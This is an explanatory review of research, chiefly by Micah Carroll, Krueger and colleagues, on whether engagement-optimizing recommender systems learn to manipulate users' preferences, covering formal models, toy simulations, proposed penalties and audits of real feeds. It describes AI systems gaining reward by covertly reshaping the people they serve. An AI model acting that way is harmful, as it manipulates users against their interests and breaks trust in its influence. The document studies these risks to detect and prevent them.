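# Micah Carroll's argument that recommender systems have incentives to manipulate users' preferences

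## Why maximizing engagement can reward changing the user

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. Companies commonly train these systems to maximize engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks or watch time. Micah Carroll, an AI researcher, argues that a system can score well on this target either by serving what people already want or by changing what they want into something easier to serve. Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team and is on leave from a PhD at UC Berkeley, according to *Micah Carroll*, a profile page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Carroll's own page lists the computer scientists Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell as doctoral advisers. Russell had already made a version of Carroll's argument.

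Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. The optimization horizon is the number of steps ahead that this total covers. A system with a horizon of one step is myopic, meaning that its score includes only the reward for the current recommendation and ignores later effects on the user. The horizon matters because changing a person often lowers the reward at first and raises it later.

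In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x$. The item's engagement value is $u_t^T x$, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The item (1, 0) therefore has a value of 1 for a user with preferences (1, 0) and 3 for a user with preferences (3, 0). Preferences in this sense are whatever drives behaviour at the moment, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this does not capture what someone wants in the long term. A preference shift is any change in the numbers in $u_t$, whatever caused it.

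### Russell's version and Carroll's

Russell's version appeared in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes the passage at length. Russell says that the way for an algorithm to maximize the probability that users click on what it shows them is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show them things they like to click on. If a platform can predict a user well, it can supply items that the user will probably click. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blames these algorithms for, among other things, the resurgence of fascism.

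That passage combines a claim about what would raise the score with a claim about what deployed algorithms have already done to the world. Freitas-Groff accepted the first claim for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubted the second. Freitas-Groff also pointed out that a recommender can make someone's clicks easier to predict just by introducing them to a new channel, which need not change what they want.

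Carroll's version is more general than Russell's because predictability is only one reason some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A platform may also have more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones, as with the two users above. The standard metrics don't count the change itself for or against the system. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system would count as performing well even if it completely overwrote a user's preferences, as long as the user stayed engaged.

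A recommender can be rewarded for changing its users without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats this as a problem of specification, in which designers tell the algorithm what result to achieve but not which means are acceptable. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs, such as a change in who uses it or what those people like. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with an audience that is easier to predict, though its designers intended only the first. The paper extends the point to any training that uses human feedback, since changing people's preferences is one way to get better feedback.

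### What has to be true

Getting from "this would raise the score" to "this is happening" takes several steps, and each can fail separately:

1. Recommendations can change what people want.
2. Some of those changes raise the training score by more than they cost.
3. The learning algorithm is able to discover this.
4. The trained system actually does it.

Even if all four hold, it does not follow that the change harms anyone. That needs its own argument.

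Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training experience. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. For example, if a recommender's accuracy would rise when its hardest-to-predict users left the platform, an incentive to drive them away is present. A myopic algorithm may never detect the effect of its recommendations on who comes back, in which case the incentive stays hidden. If the engineers add an outer training loop that selects whichever version of the system did best over a longer period, they may reveal the incentive without changing the performance metric. Krueger and colleagues built small test environments to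 check for this effect. A revealed incentive can still go unpursued, because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard or because ordinary gains in accuracy improve performance more.

The presence of an incentive is therefore the easiest of the three to establish, because one can work it out on paper from a model of how people change. Whether training reveals the incentive to the system depends on the learning algorithm and the training setup, and whether the system pursues it has to be observed. A system that does not try to change its users may still have the incentive, because training may have hidden it or may not have run for long enough.

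*User Manipulation in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, 2023), the abstract for a talk in Cambridge on 15 March 2023, treats theory as having shown that systems optimizing long-term engagement have an incentive to manipulate users. It leaves open whether recommendations are "sufficient to manipulate users" and whether real systems will act on the incentive.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contains the most careful statement of the part that Carroll took as settled. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an RL problem, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The paper's variant allows several reward functions, one for each "cognitive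 state" $\theta$ that the person might be in, and lets the system's actions move the person between these states. A cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, so it does not preserve Freitas-Groff's distinction between informing people and changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues defend this on the practical ground that current methods for learning preferences from behaviour cannot separate the two either.

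With several reward functions available, someone has to decide which one scores each step. Training on engagement makes that decision by default. A click at step $t$ comes from the user as they are at step $t$, so the click records the verdict of that moment's self. Adding up clicks over a horizon of $H$ steps gives

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

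where $\theta_t$ is the user's cognitive state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the state of everything outside the user's head before and after it. The authors call this the real-time reward objective. It has some intuitive appeal, since the person living through a moment seems like the right person to judge it. The trouble is that $\theta_t$ depends on earlier actions. Today's recommendations partly determine who will be judging tomorrow's.

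Their main example has a user called Bob. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores a push towards conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at +10. Converted Bob scores a push at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob starts out ordinary, and the totals come out as follows:

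| Horizon (steps) | Push every time | Never push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, pushing Bob yields a total reward of $100H - 200$ and leaving him alone yields $10H$, so pushing yields more when there are three or more steps. Bob's objection lowers the reward only once, because his changed preferences determine the scores after that.

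A defender of the objective could accept this result and say that, if the numbers are right, converted Bob really is having a better time and the system did him a favour. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of Bob's different selves can be put on a common scale and added up, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting ordinary Bob's objection grow with the horizon, so that it always outweighs the later gains, doesn't help either, because converted Bob could inflate his scores in response and the escalation would have no end.

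An example in the paper's appendix seems harder to dismiss, because no version of the user wants the influence. The original self scores being left alone at 5 and being pushed at 0. The changed self scores them at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer to be left alone by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving the person alone totals 15, while pushing twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Pushing does better under the real-time objective only because the changed self scores both options higher.

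Influencing users is not always bad. The same paper describes a user called Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energized. Her example uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the incentive to influence her is the same, yet many people would call the nudge good, while others would call it paternalistic. The mathematics can identify an incentive to influence someone, but whether acting on it would wrong that person depends on facts the model leaves out.

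The paper's formal definition of an influence incentive is wider than the everyday idea. The incentive exists when every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) makes the person's reward function evolve differently from how it would have evolved had the system done nothing. This includes side effects. If a designer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift people's tastes, that would count as an incentive. The definition also needs a baseline of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something. Carroll and his coauthors acknowledge this difficulty and say designers have more reason to be cautious where the baseline is especially hard to pin down.

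### How far ahead the system optimizes

Carroll and colleagues show that the length of the horizon has several effects at once, which reconciles earlier results that seem to conflict. Bob's table suggests that keeping the horizon at one or two steps would be an easy fix, and Krueger and colleagues had argued for myopic systems on roughly these grounds. Other researchers had found cases where a one-step horizon creates the problem or a longer one cures it.

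In some ways, a short training horizon makes a system less able or less likely to influence users. If a way of influencing someone takes ten steps, a system whose training objective covers five cannot carry it out during training. Even when influence is possible, it may take time to make up for the initial loss, as it does with Bob.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes that second effect to settings with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two cognitive states, where the user can't return to the original state after changing. The theorem applies if the long-run average reward per step that the system can get after the user has changed is higher, by some fixed amount, than the best it can get without ever changing the user. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the user. This is because the system loses reward only once by changing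 the user, while the total gain from the higher average grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss.

The condition is mild because it requires only that some reachable change makes the user more rewarding on average, which is Carroll's premise that some preferences are easier to satisfy. Bob falls outside the theorem because he reverts when the pushing stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem puts no limit on how long "long enough" is. It also describes optimal policies, so in Krueger's terms it shows that an incentive exists, but not whether any real learner would find it.

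With clickbait, by contrast, planning further ahead removes the bad incentive. In the paper's example, a user gets more immediate reward from clickbait than from ordinary news, but clickbait leaves them disillusioned with the quality of the recommendations, which makes their later engagement worth less. A myopic system serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, because its objective doesn't include the later loss. A system that always plans further ahead serves news. If a session has a known last step, the optimal policy serves news until then and finishes with clickbait, because there is no later engagement to lose. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

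The effect of a longer horizon depends on when a particular kind of influence lowers reward and when it raises it, and the relationship need not run in one direction. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing yields a reward of 1 per step, while influence yields -10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps and suboptimal for anything shorter or longer. In another case, which the authors admit is contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

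A real platform would face many kinds of influence at once, each taking effect over a different length of time. The authors describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait. The longer horizon gives the system an incentive to build addictive habits, which a one-step system could not have planned, and shortening it again brings the clickbait back. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive, though adjusting it can still help when the designers of a particular product know which kind of influence worries them most.

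It can be hard to tell what a recommender's horizon is, meaning how far ahead it optimizes. According to Carroll and colleagues, most deployed recommenders optimize engagement myopically, which gives them little reason to influence users in ways that lower engagement at first and raise it later. However, a system that chooses greedily can still learn long-horizon behaviour if its metric covers a longer period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system, which they attribute to YouTube in 2016, that picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That total depends on what the user and the recommender do after the current video. Engineers deploy the system, collect data on how sessions went, retrain the predictor and deploy again. Each round evaluates the current policy and then improves on it, as a standard family of RL algorithms does. If the predictions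 are accurate enough, the loop converges on the same behaviour that long-horizon RL would find. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are difficult to get, that real users and catalogues keep changing, and that platforms filter and re-rank what the model proposes. They say nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice. They suggest treating the effective horizon of such a system as the longest one contained in its metrics, whatever its designers call it.

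## Whether learning systems act on the incentive in simulation

Krueger and colleagues had already studied a simplified version of the retraining problem in 2020. They took learners meant to optimize only for the current step, put a second optimization process around them, and checked whether the learners began to accept worse results now in exchange for easier inputs later.

The easier inputs would come from auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. The shift can be in who uses the system or in what they like. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which may make clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues also cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, and they presume that it makes people more interested in such stories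 too. ADS isn't bad in itself. A collision warning system, for example, is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts, and doing so changes its data.

### A prediction problem with a loophole

A learner may fail to act on an incentive because the incentive is hidden or because the learner is too weak to exploit it. To distinguish these cases, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner able to discover the incentive should also act on it.

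In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The first number is random, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, while a hidden switch is on, and exactly 0 while it is off. The second is always random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is squared error, so the best prediction on any single step is 0 for both numbers. But the learner has a loophole, because predicting more than 0.5 for the second number turns the switch off for the next step.

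A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but one step later it lowers the expected squared error on the first number by $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, a learner that counted both steps would reduce its total error by deliberately predicting the second number less accurately.

Ordinary training passes this test because it adjusts predictions to reduce the error on the current step, without accounting for how today's prediction affects tomorrow's difficulty. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The outer loop compared the learners' errors on the last step of each interval. By then, a learner that had been predicting above 0.5 faced an easier first number, so it could beat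 a learner that had predicted 0 throughout. With large populations and short intervals, learners trained this way often failed the test. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that fails by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

The outer loop looks further ahead than the learners do, but the second unit test shows that this only partly explains the trouble it causes. In the test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point, so a properly myopic learner should always defect. Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop picks up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated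 on the previous step too, so it tends to be collecting the benefit of that earlier move when the outer loop compares scores.

They also got cooperation with no outer loop, using Q-learning, an RL algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. With the weight on future rewards set to zero, the agent still ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The experimenters had fixed the starting state and planted one artificial memory, and without those steps the agent learned to defect in every run. This is weak evidence about how often the problem would arise in practice, but it does show that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

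The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next step easier has moved to another copy before it can benefit. Under population-based training, making the next step easier even hurts the learner, because a competitor gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with a one-step interval, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

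### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put on top. The user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in that type of article, and that interest goes up. The experiment used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. In the trials with it, the outer loop selected for accuracy every ten steps.

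The simulation's rules guaranteed some ADS, so the experiment tested whether the outer loop would add to it. The outer loop made both the audience and its interests change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up the whole audience.

Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because greater accuracy could also explain faster drift. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, and in this environment an accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, which strengthens their taste for it. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more drift than the others, and at low levels of accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. They call their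 toy environment "an extremely crude representation of reality", and there is no reason to expect the same 60% threshold elsewhere.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the site diverging, so that what works in one may not work in another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, re-ran the environment with 100 random seeds and found that swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later improved accuracy and increased drift.

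Farquhar and colleagues tried a different remedy. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it scored each one as if users' preferences had followed some default course, such as staying where they started or developing under random recommendations, so a recommender got no credit for clicks it won by changing people's tastes. Preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because users in this environment grow fonder of whatever they see. Since some of the drift came from selection and some would have happened whatever the incentives were, a change in users' preferences is not enough to show that a system was acting on an incentive to change them.

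In these experiments, choosing which myopic learners to keep was enough to produce influence over later steps. By the same logic, a company that trains several versions of a myopic recommender and repeatedly keeps the one with the best metrics could end up selecting for long-term influence. This would require each version to keep the same users long enough to benefit from having changed them.

### Carroll's simulated users

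Krueger and colleagues specified by hand how users would change and trained their recommender only to predict clicks. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used RL to train recommenders directly for long-term engagement. They also wanted to let platforms forecast how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. They used simulated users because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so they could not have checked the forecasts against them.

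In the simulation, preferences and content are both directions on a circle. An item is worth most to a user when its direction matches their preference and least when it is opposite. Users start out clustered around 130°. At each step the recommender shows a mix of content, and the user picks an item, usually one that suits them.

The user's preferences then change according to a model adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. A user who has just seen a feed full of one kind of content expects more of it, and becomes more likely to adopt preferences that such a feed would satisfy. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences towards one kind of content by filling their feeds with it.

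Some preferences lead to more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, which makes those users easier to serve. Both points attract users, and engagement is higher at 270°.

The forecasting model learned from the kind of interaction histories a platform would already have, which recorded only what the recommender had shown and what the user had picked. There were 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, and 7,500 were used for training. A neural network estimated the user's current preferences from the history, and a fixed formula converted that estimate into a predicted choice from the next feed. Training adjusted the network when the prediction was wrong. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and his coauthors ran the model forward and fed its simulated choices back in as if they were real.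 The estimates were almost as good as those from an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change.

Carroll and colleagues make the strong assumption that a fixed, known formula describes how people choose given what they want. They argue that some assumption like this is nearly unavoidable, since only the choices are visible. Their estimates held up when they made the formula moderately wrong and got worse when they made it more wrong. A bad formula also predicted choices less well, which would give a platform some warning that the formula was wrong.

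### The penalty and the scores

Carroll and colleagues penalized departures from two reference points that they considered reasonably safe, without trying to define which preference shifts are good. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the user's natural preference shifts, meaning the preferences the same user would have developed with a random recommender.

The penalty works by judging the same chosen items several times. Let $E_{\text{now}}$ be their total engagement value under the preferences the user has at the time, $E_{\text{start}}$ their value under the initial preferences, and $E_{\text{nat}}$ their value under the natural ones. The penalized objective is

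$$E_{\text{now}} - \nu_1 (E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{start}}) - \nu_2 (E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{nat}})$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. If both are one third, this equals one third of $E_{\text{now}} + E_{\text{start}} + E_{\text{nat}}$. The authors gave the three terms equal weight, and their combined score is this sum.

The main results come from what they call the oracle condition, in which the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and the evaluation used the true rules of preference change:

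| Value of the chosen items | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Plain RL got 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but the items its users picked had about zero value under their initial preferences and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Plain RL was not trained on either of these measures, so its poor results on them are informative. It raised engagement by shifting users' preferences. The paper's plots show it gathering users into one region of the circle, while under the random recommender they stay more spread out and drift towards the opposite attractor.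 The myopic system pushed users in the same direction as RL, though less strongly.

The 16.05 for penalized RL is less informative. Training maximized that quantity, so the high number shows that the optimization worked, but not whether the score measures anything users would care about. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with plain RL, to below the level of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, which seems to be an understatement.

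A real platform would not know the true rules and would have good reason not to train an unsafe system on its users. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned forecasting model, then tested them on the simulated users. The penalty still worked, with the penalized version getting a combined score of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model was less reliable for detecting unsafe systems. When they also used it for scoring, the unpenalized system got 7.17, more than twice its true score. The penalized system still ranked higher, but a platform relying on these scores would have badly underestimated how far the unpenalized system had departed from the safe shifts.

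### How much the simulation proves

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations change users' preferences and some of those changes increase the learner's reward. They tested whether a learner would discover this and act on it. They acknowledge choosing a setup in which RL would act on the incentive, and say that "not all real settings will necessarily have that property".

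Several other choices made the strategy easier to find. The recommender had only six kinds of feed, and users had to pick something from every feed. To speed up training, the researchers also gave the recommender running estimates of each user's preferences, calculated from the true rules. They point out that this doesn't change which policy is optimal. It may well change whether a learner finds that policy, though, and a real system would have to infer the same information from clicks. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons a system might never pursue an incentive it has.

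The simulation is best read as an existence proof. A standard RL algorithm, with no instruction to influence anyone, learned to move users when doing so increased its reward and was fairly easy. The result doesn't estimate how often those conditions hold outside the simulation. It also can't show harm, since a direction on a circle is neither good nor bad for anyone. Carroll and colleagues reasonably ask what we would think if the circle stood for political opinion, but the worry then comes from the reader's views about politics, not from the experiment.

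### Objections to the natural baseline

Carroll and colleagues base their idea of natural preference shifts on an imaginary user who can see all the available content and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a random recommender as an approximation. This removes the system's choices about what to show, but users still see a feed, and its contents depend on the catalogue. In the news environment that Farquhar and colleagues re-ran, random recommendations shifted preferences too.

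Even a perfect measurement of how someone would have changed without the recommender might be a poor standard, because people left to themselves can also change for the worse. Carroll and colleagues made this criticism of their own earlier proposal in 2024. A system that takes natural development as its standard isn't designed to help anyone do better than they would have on their own. They also used the example of a man called Derek to show that the standard can reward harmful influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it, so his natural preferences still favor being a poet. An assistant scored by those preferences does best by pushing him to become a poet and keeping him one, even though he comes to hate it.

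The penalty may also discourage changes that people would welcome. Someone who learns about a subject from their feed and then wants more of it has moved away from both reference points. Krueger and colleagues warned about this in 2020, when they distinguished having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They usually preferred the first, since they did not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Farquhar and colleagues' method is designed to achieve the first. Carroll's penalty is closer to the second, because a system can most easily satisfy a user's initial and current preferences with the same items if those preferences stay similar. The scores are consistent with this: the items chosen under penalized RL matched users' initial preferences better than their current ones, scoring 6.21 on the former and 5.28 on the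 latter.

Carroll and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2022, writing that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless systems. They present this as deliberate caution. A large departure from the safe shifts is meant to prompt further investigation, and they describe the work as "only a first step". That is a good answer for a monitoring tool, where a false alarm takes someone an afternoon to check. It is less convincing for a training objective, because the system learns to avoid harmless changes along with harmful ones. Their 2024 paper compared natural shifts with seven other objectives and found that each of the eight either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing.

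## What is known about real platforms

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 simulation paper that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Researchers have since learned a good deal about whether real feeds can change people, but much less about whether any deployed system changes people because doing so raises the score it optimizes.

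### What would count as manipulation

Manipulation is hard to identify on real platforms partly because there is no agreed definition of it. In a 2023 paper, Carroll, Krueger and colleagues sorted the existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

"Incentive" has roughly the same meaning here as in Krueger's earlier work. For example, a recommender might have an incentive to steer someone into a long video series, because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent time on. That reluctance increases watch time even if the viewer has lost interest.

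A system that did this once while trying random recommendations would seem different from one that did it reliably. The paper says a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and it takes no position on whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system's influence and see whether the system adapts to keep its effect on them. There is no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

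Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. Asking users whether they noticed being influenced is an unreliable measure of covertness, because they may be mistaken and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Even the system's engineers may not know what strategies it has learned.

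Harm is the most contentious axis, since any line between good and bad influence reflects somebody's values. But if a definition left out harm and counted all intentional influence as manipulation, it would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

In Carroll and colleagues' account, an incentive to manipulate users is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never pursue the incentive, and an untrained system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving manipulatively anyway. The untrained case is mostly of philosophical interest, and they expect training incentives to produce a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

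### Angry posts, clickbait and closed systems

The paper's most suggestive examples from real platforms are angry content and clickbait. A ranking model could learn that sensational wording or an infuriating topic predicts engagement, and rank such posts higher. Platforms have had to add explicit measures to demote them. Carroll and colleagues call this "some evidence" that real systems may have learned manipulative behaviour, but accept that social networks and supply and demand probably explain part of it.

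A company's response to criticism proves little, because a firm under public pressure may change even a harmless product. YouTube's history is better evidence. Arvind Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because clickbait thumbnails had become ubiquitous. The old metric had rewarded something its designers did not want. But misleading thumbnails can attract clicks without changing what users prefer, so this doesn't show that the system changed anyone's preferences.

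Outsiders can't easily find out more because most popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them. Twitter published some of its code but, as of 2023, not the trained model weights that auditors would most need to check for manipulation. The companies could investigate their own systems, but they have little reason to publish damaging findings. Even a researcher with full access would have to decide what to compare the feed with. Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all, and the estimate of how much the system had changed someone could depend on which comparison the researcher chose.

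### How far ahead real feeds optimize

Large companies have used RL in recommendation. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited work by YouTube, Meta and others and said it had brought significant gains in real-world performance. In one of these projects, Facebook used RL to help decide which notifications to send. The algorithm could plan ahead, though that alone doesn't show that planning ahead helped. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote only that many platforms "seem to be considering" more powerful RL aimed at long-term metrics.

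The main feeds, as described in the same period, seem more myopic. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, almost every social media recommender is built around predicting engagement. Companies may care more about whether people keep coming back, but they have no good way to tell how showing a single post affects that, whereas engagement gives them feedback on every post. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

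The public evidence therefore shows that large platforms use RL, but it doesn't settle whether long-horizon RL controls their main feeds today. Some sceptics think that even recommenders trained with RL mostly repeat what worked before, without making plans. If they are right, feeds probably don't plan to manipulate users, but they could still end up doing so, since Krueger's outer loop produced long-term influence just by copying the learners that had scored best.

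### Whether a feed shows people what they want

Carroll also co-wrote a study of Twitter's feed, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, reporting the emotions in each tweet, their own reactions to it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

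The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the ratings vary between tweets. By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the political ones less (0.18 SD).

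Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reduce their contact with views they dislike.

The audit tests whether a feed matches what people say they want. It didn't follow users over time, so it can't show whether the feed had changed what they want. If a recommender had thoroughly reshaped its users' stated preferences, they should, if anything, say they want more of what it shows them. But Carroll's formal model counts whatever drives behaviour as a preference, so someone's clicking habits could shift without their survey answers changing. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed used for comparison,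 because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

A later study of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) scored posts for the values they expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with participants' own values. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified were slightly negatively correlated with participants' own, at −0.15.

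Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies give X's recommender system a wrong picture of what users like. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things they object to, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The system may therefore treat an argument as a sign of interest and show the user more of the same. Its model of the user would then become less accurate without the user changing. The researchers have not yet tested this causally, and their data on participants' own engagement came from only 149 people.

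One response is to ask users how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender account for their answers. It could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Their approval would be a weak safeguard on its own, since Bob, in Carroll's example, would also approve after being converted. Platforms would also have a conflict of interest whenever people asked to use them less. Even simpler requests can be awkward to make on TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's feed with accounts they controlled. They found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove unwanted content, but that the interface makes the option hard to find.

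### Experiments that change the feed

Finding out whether feeds change people requires an experiment. In the best-known one, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. This changed the political content they saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, argue that turning an algorithm off is the wrong test if its effects outlast it. They randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching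 it off:

| Outcome (effect in SD) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people newly exposed to it began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This would explain the asymmetry, because people who turn the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. However,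 the comparison for switching the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 people who had originally chosen a chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

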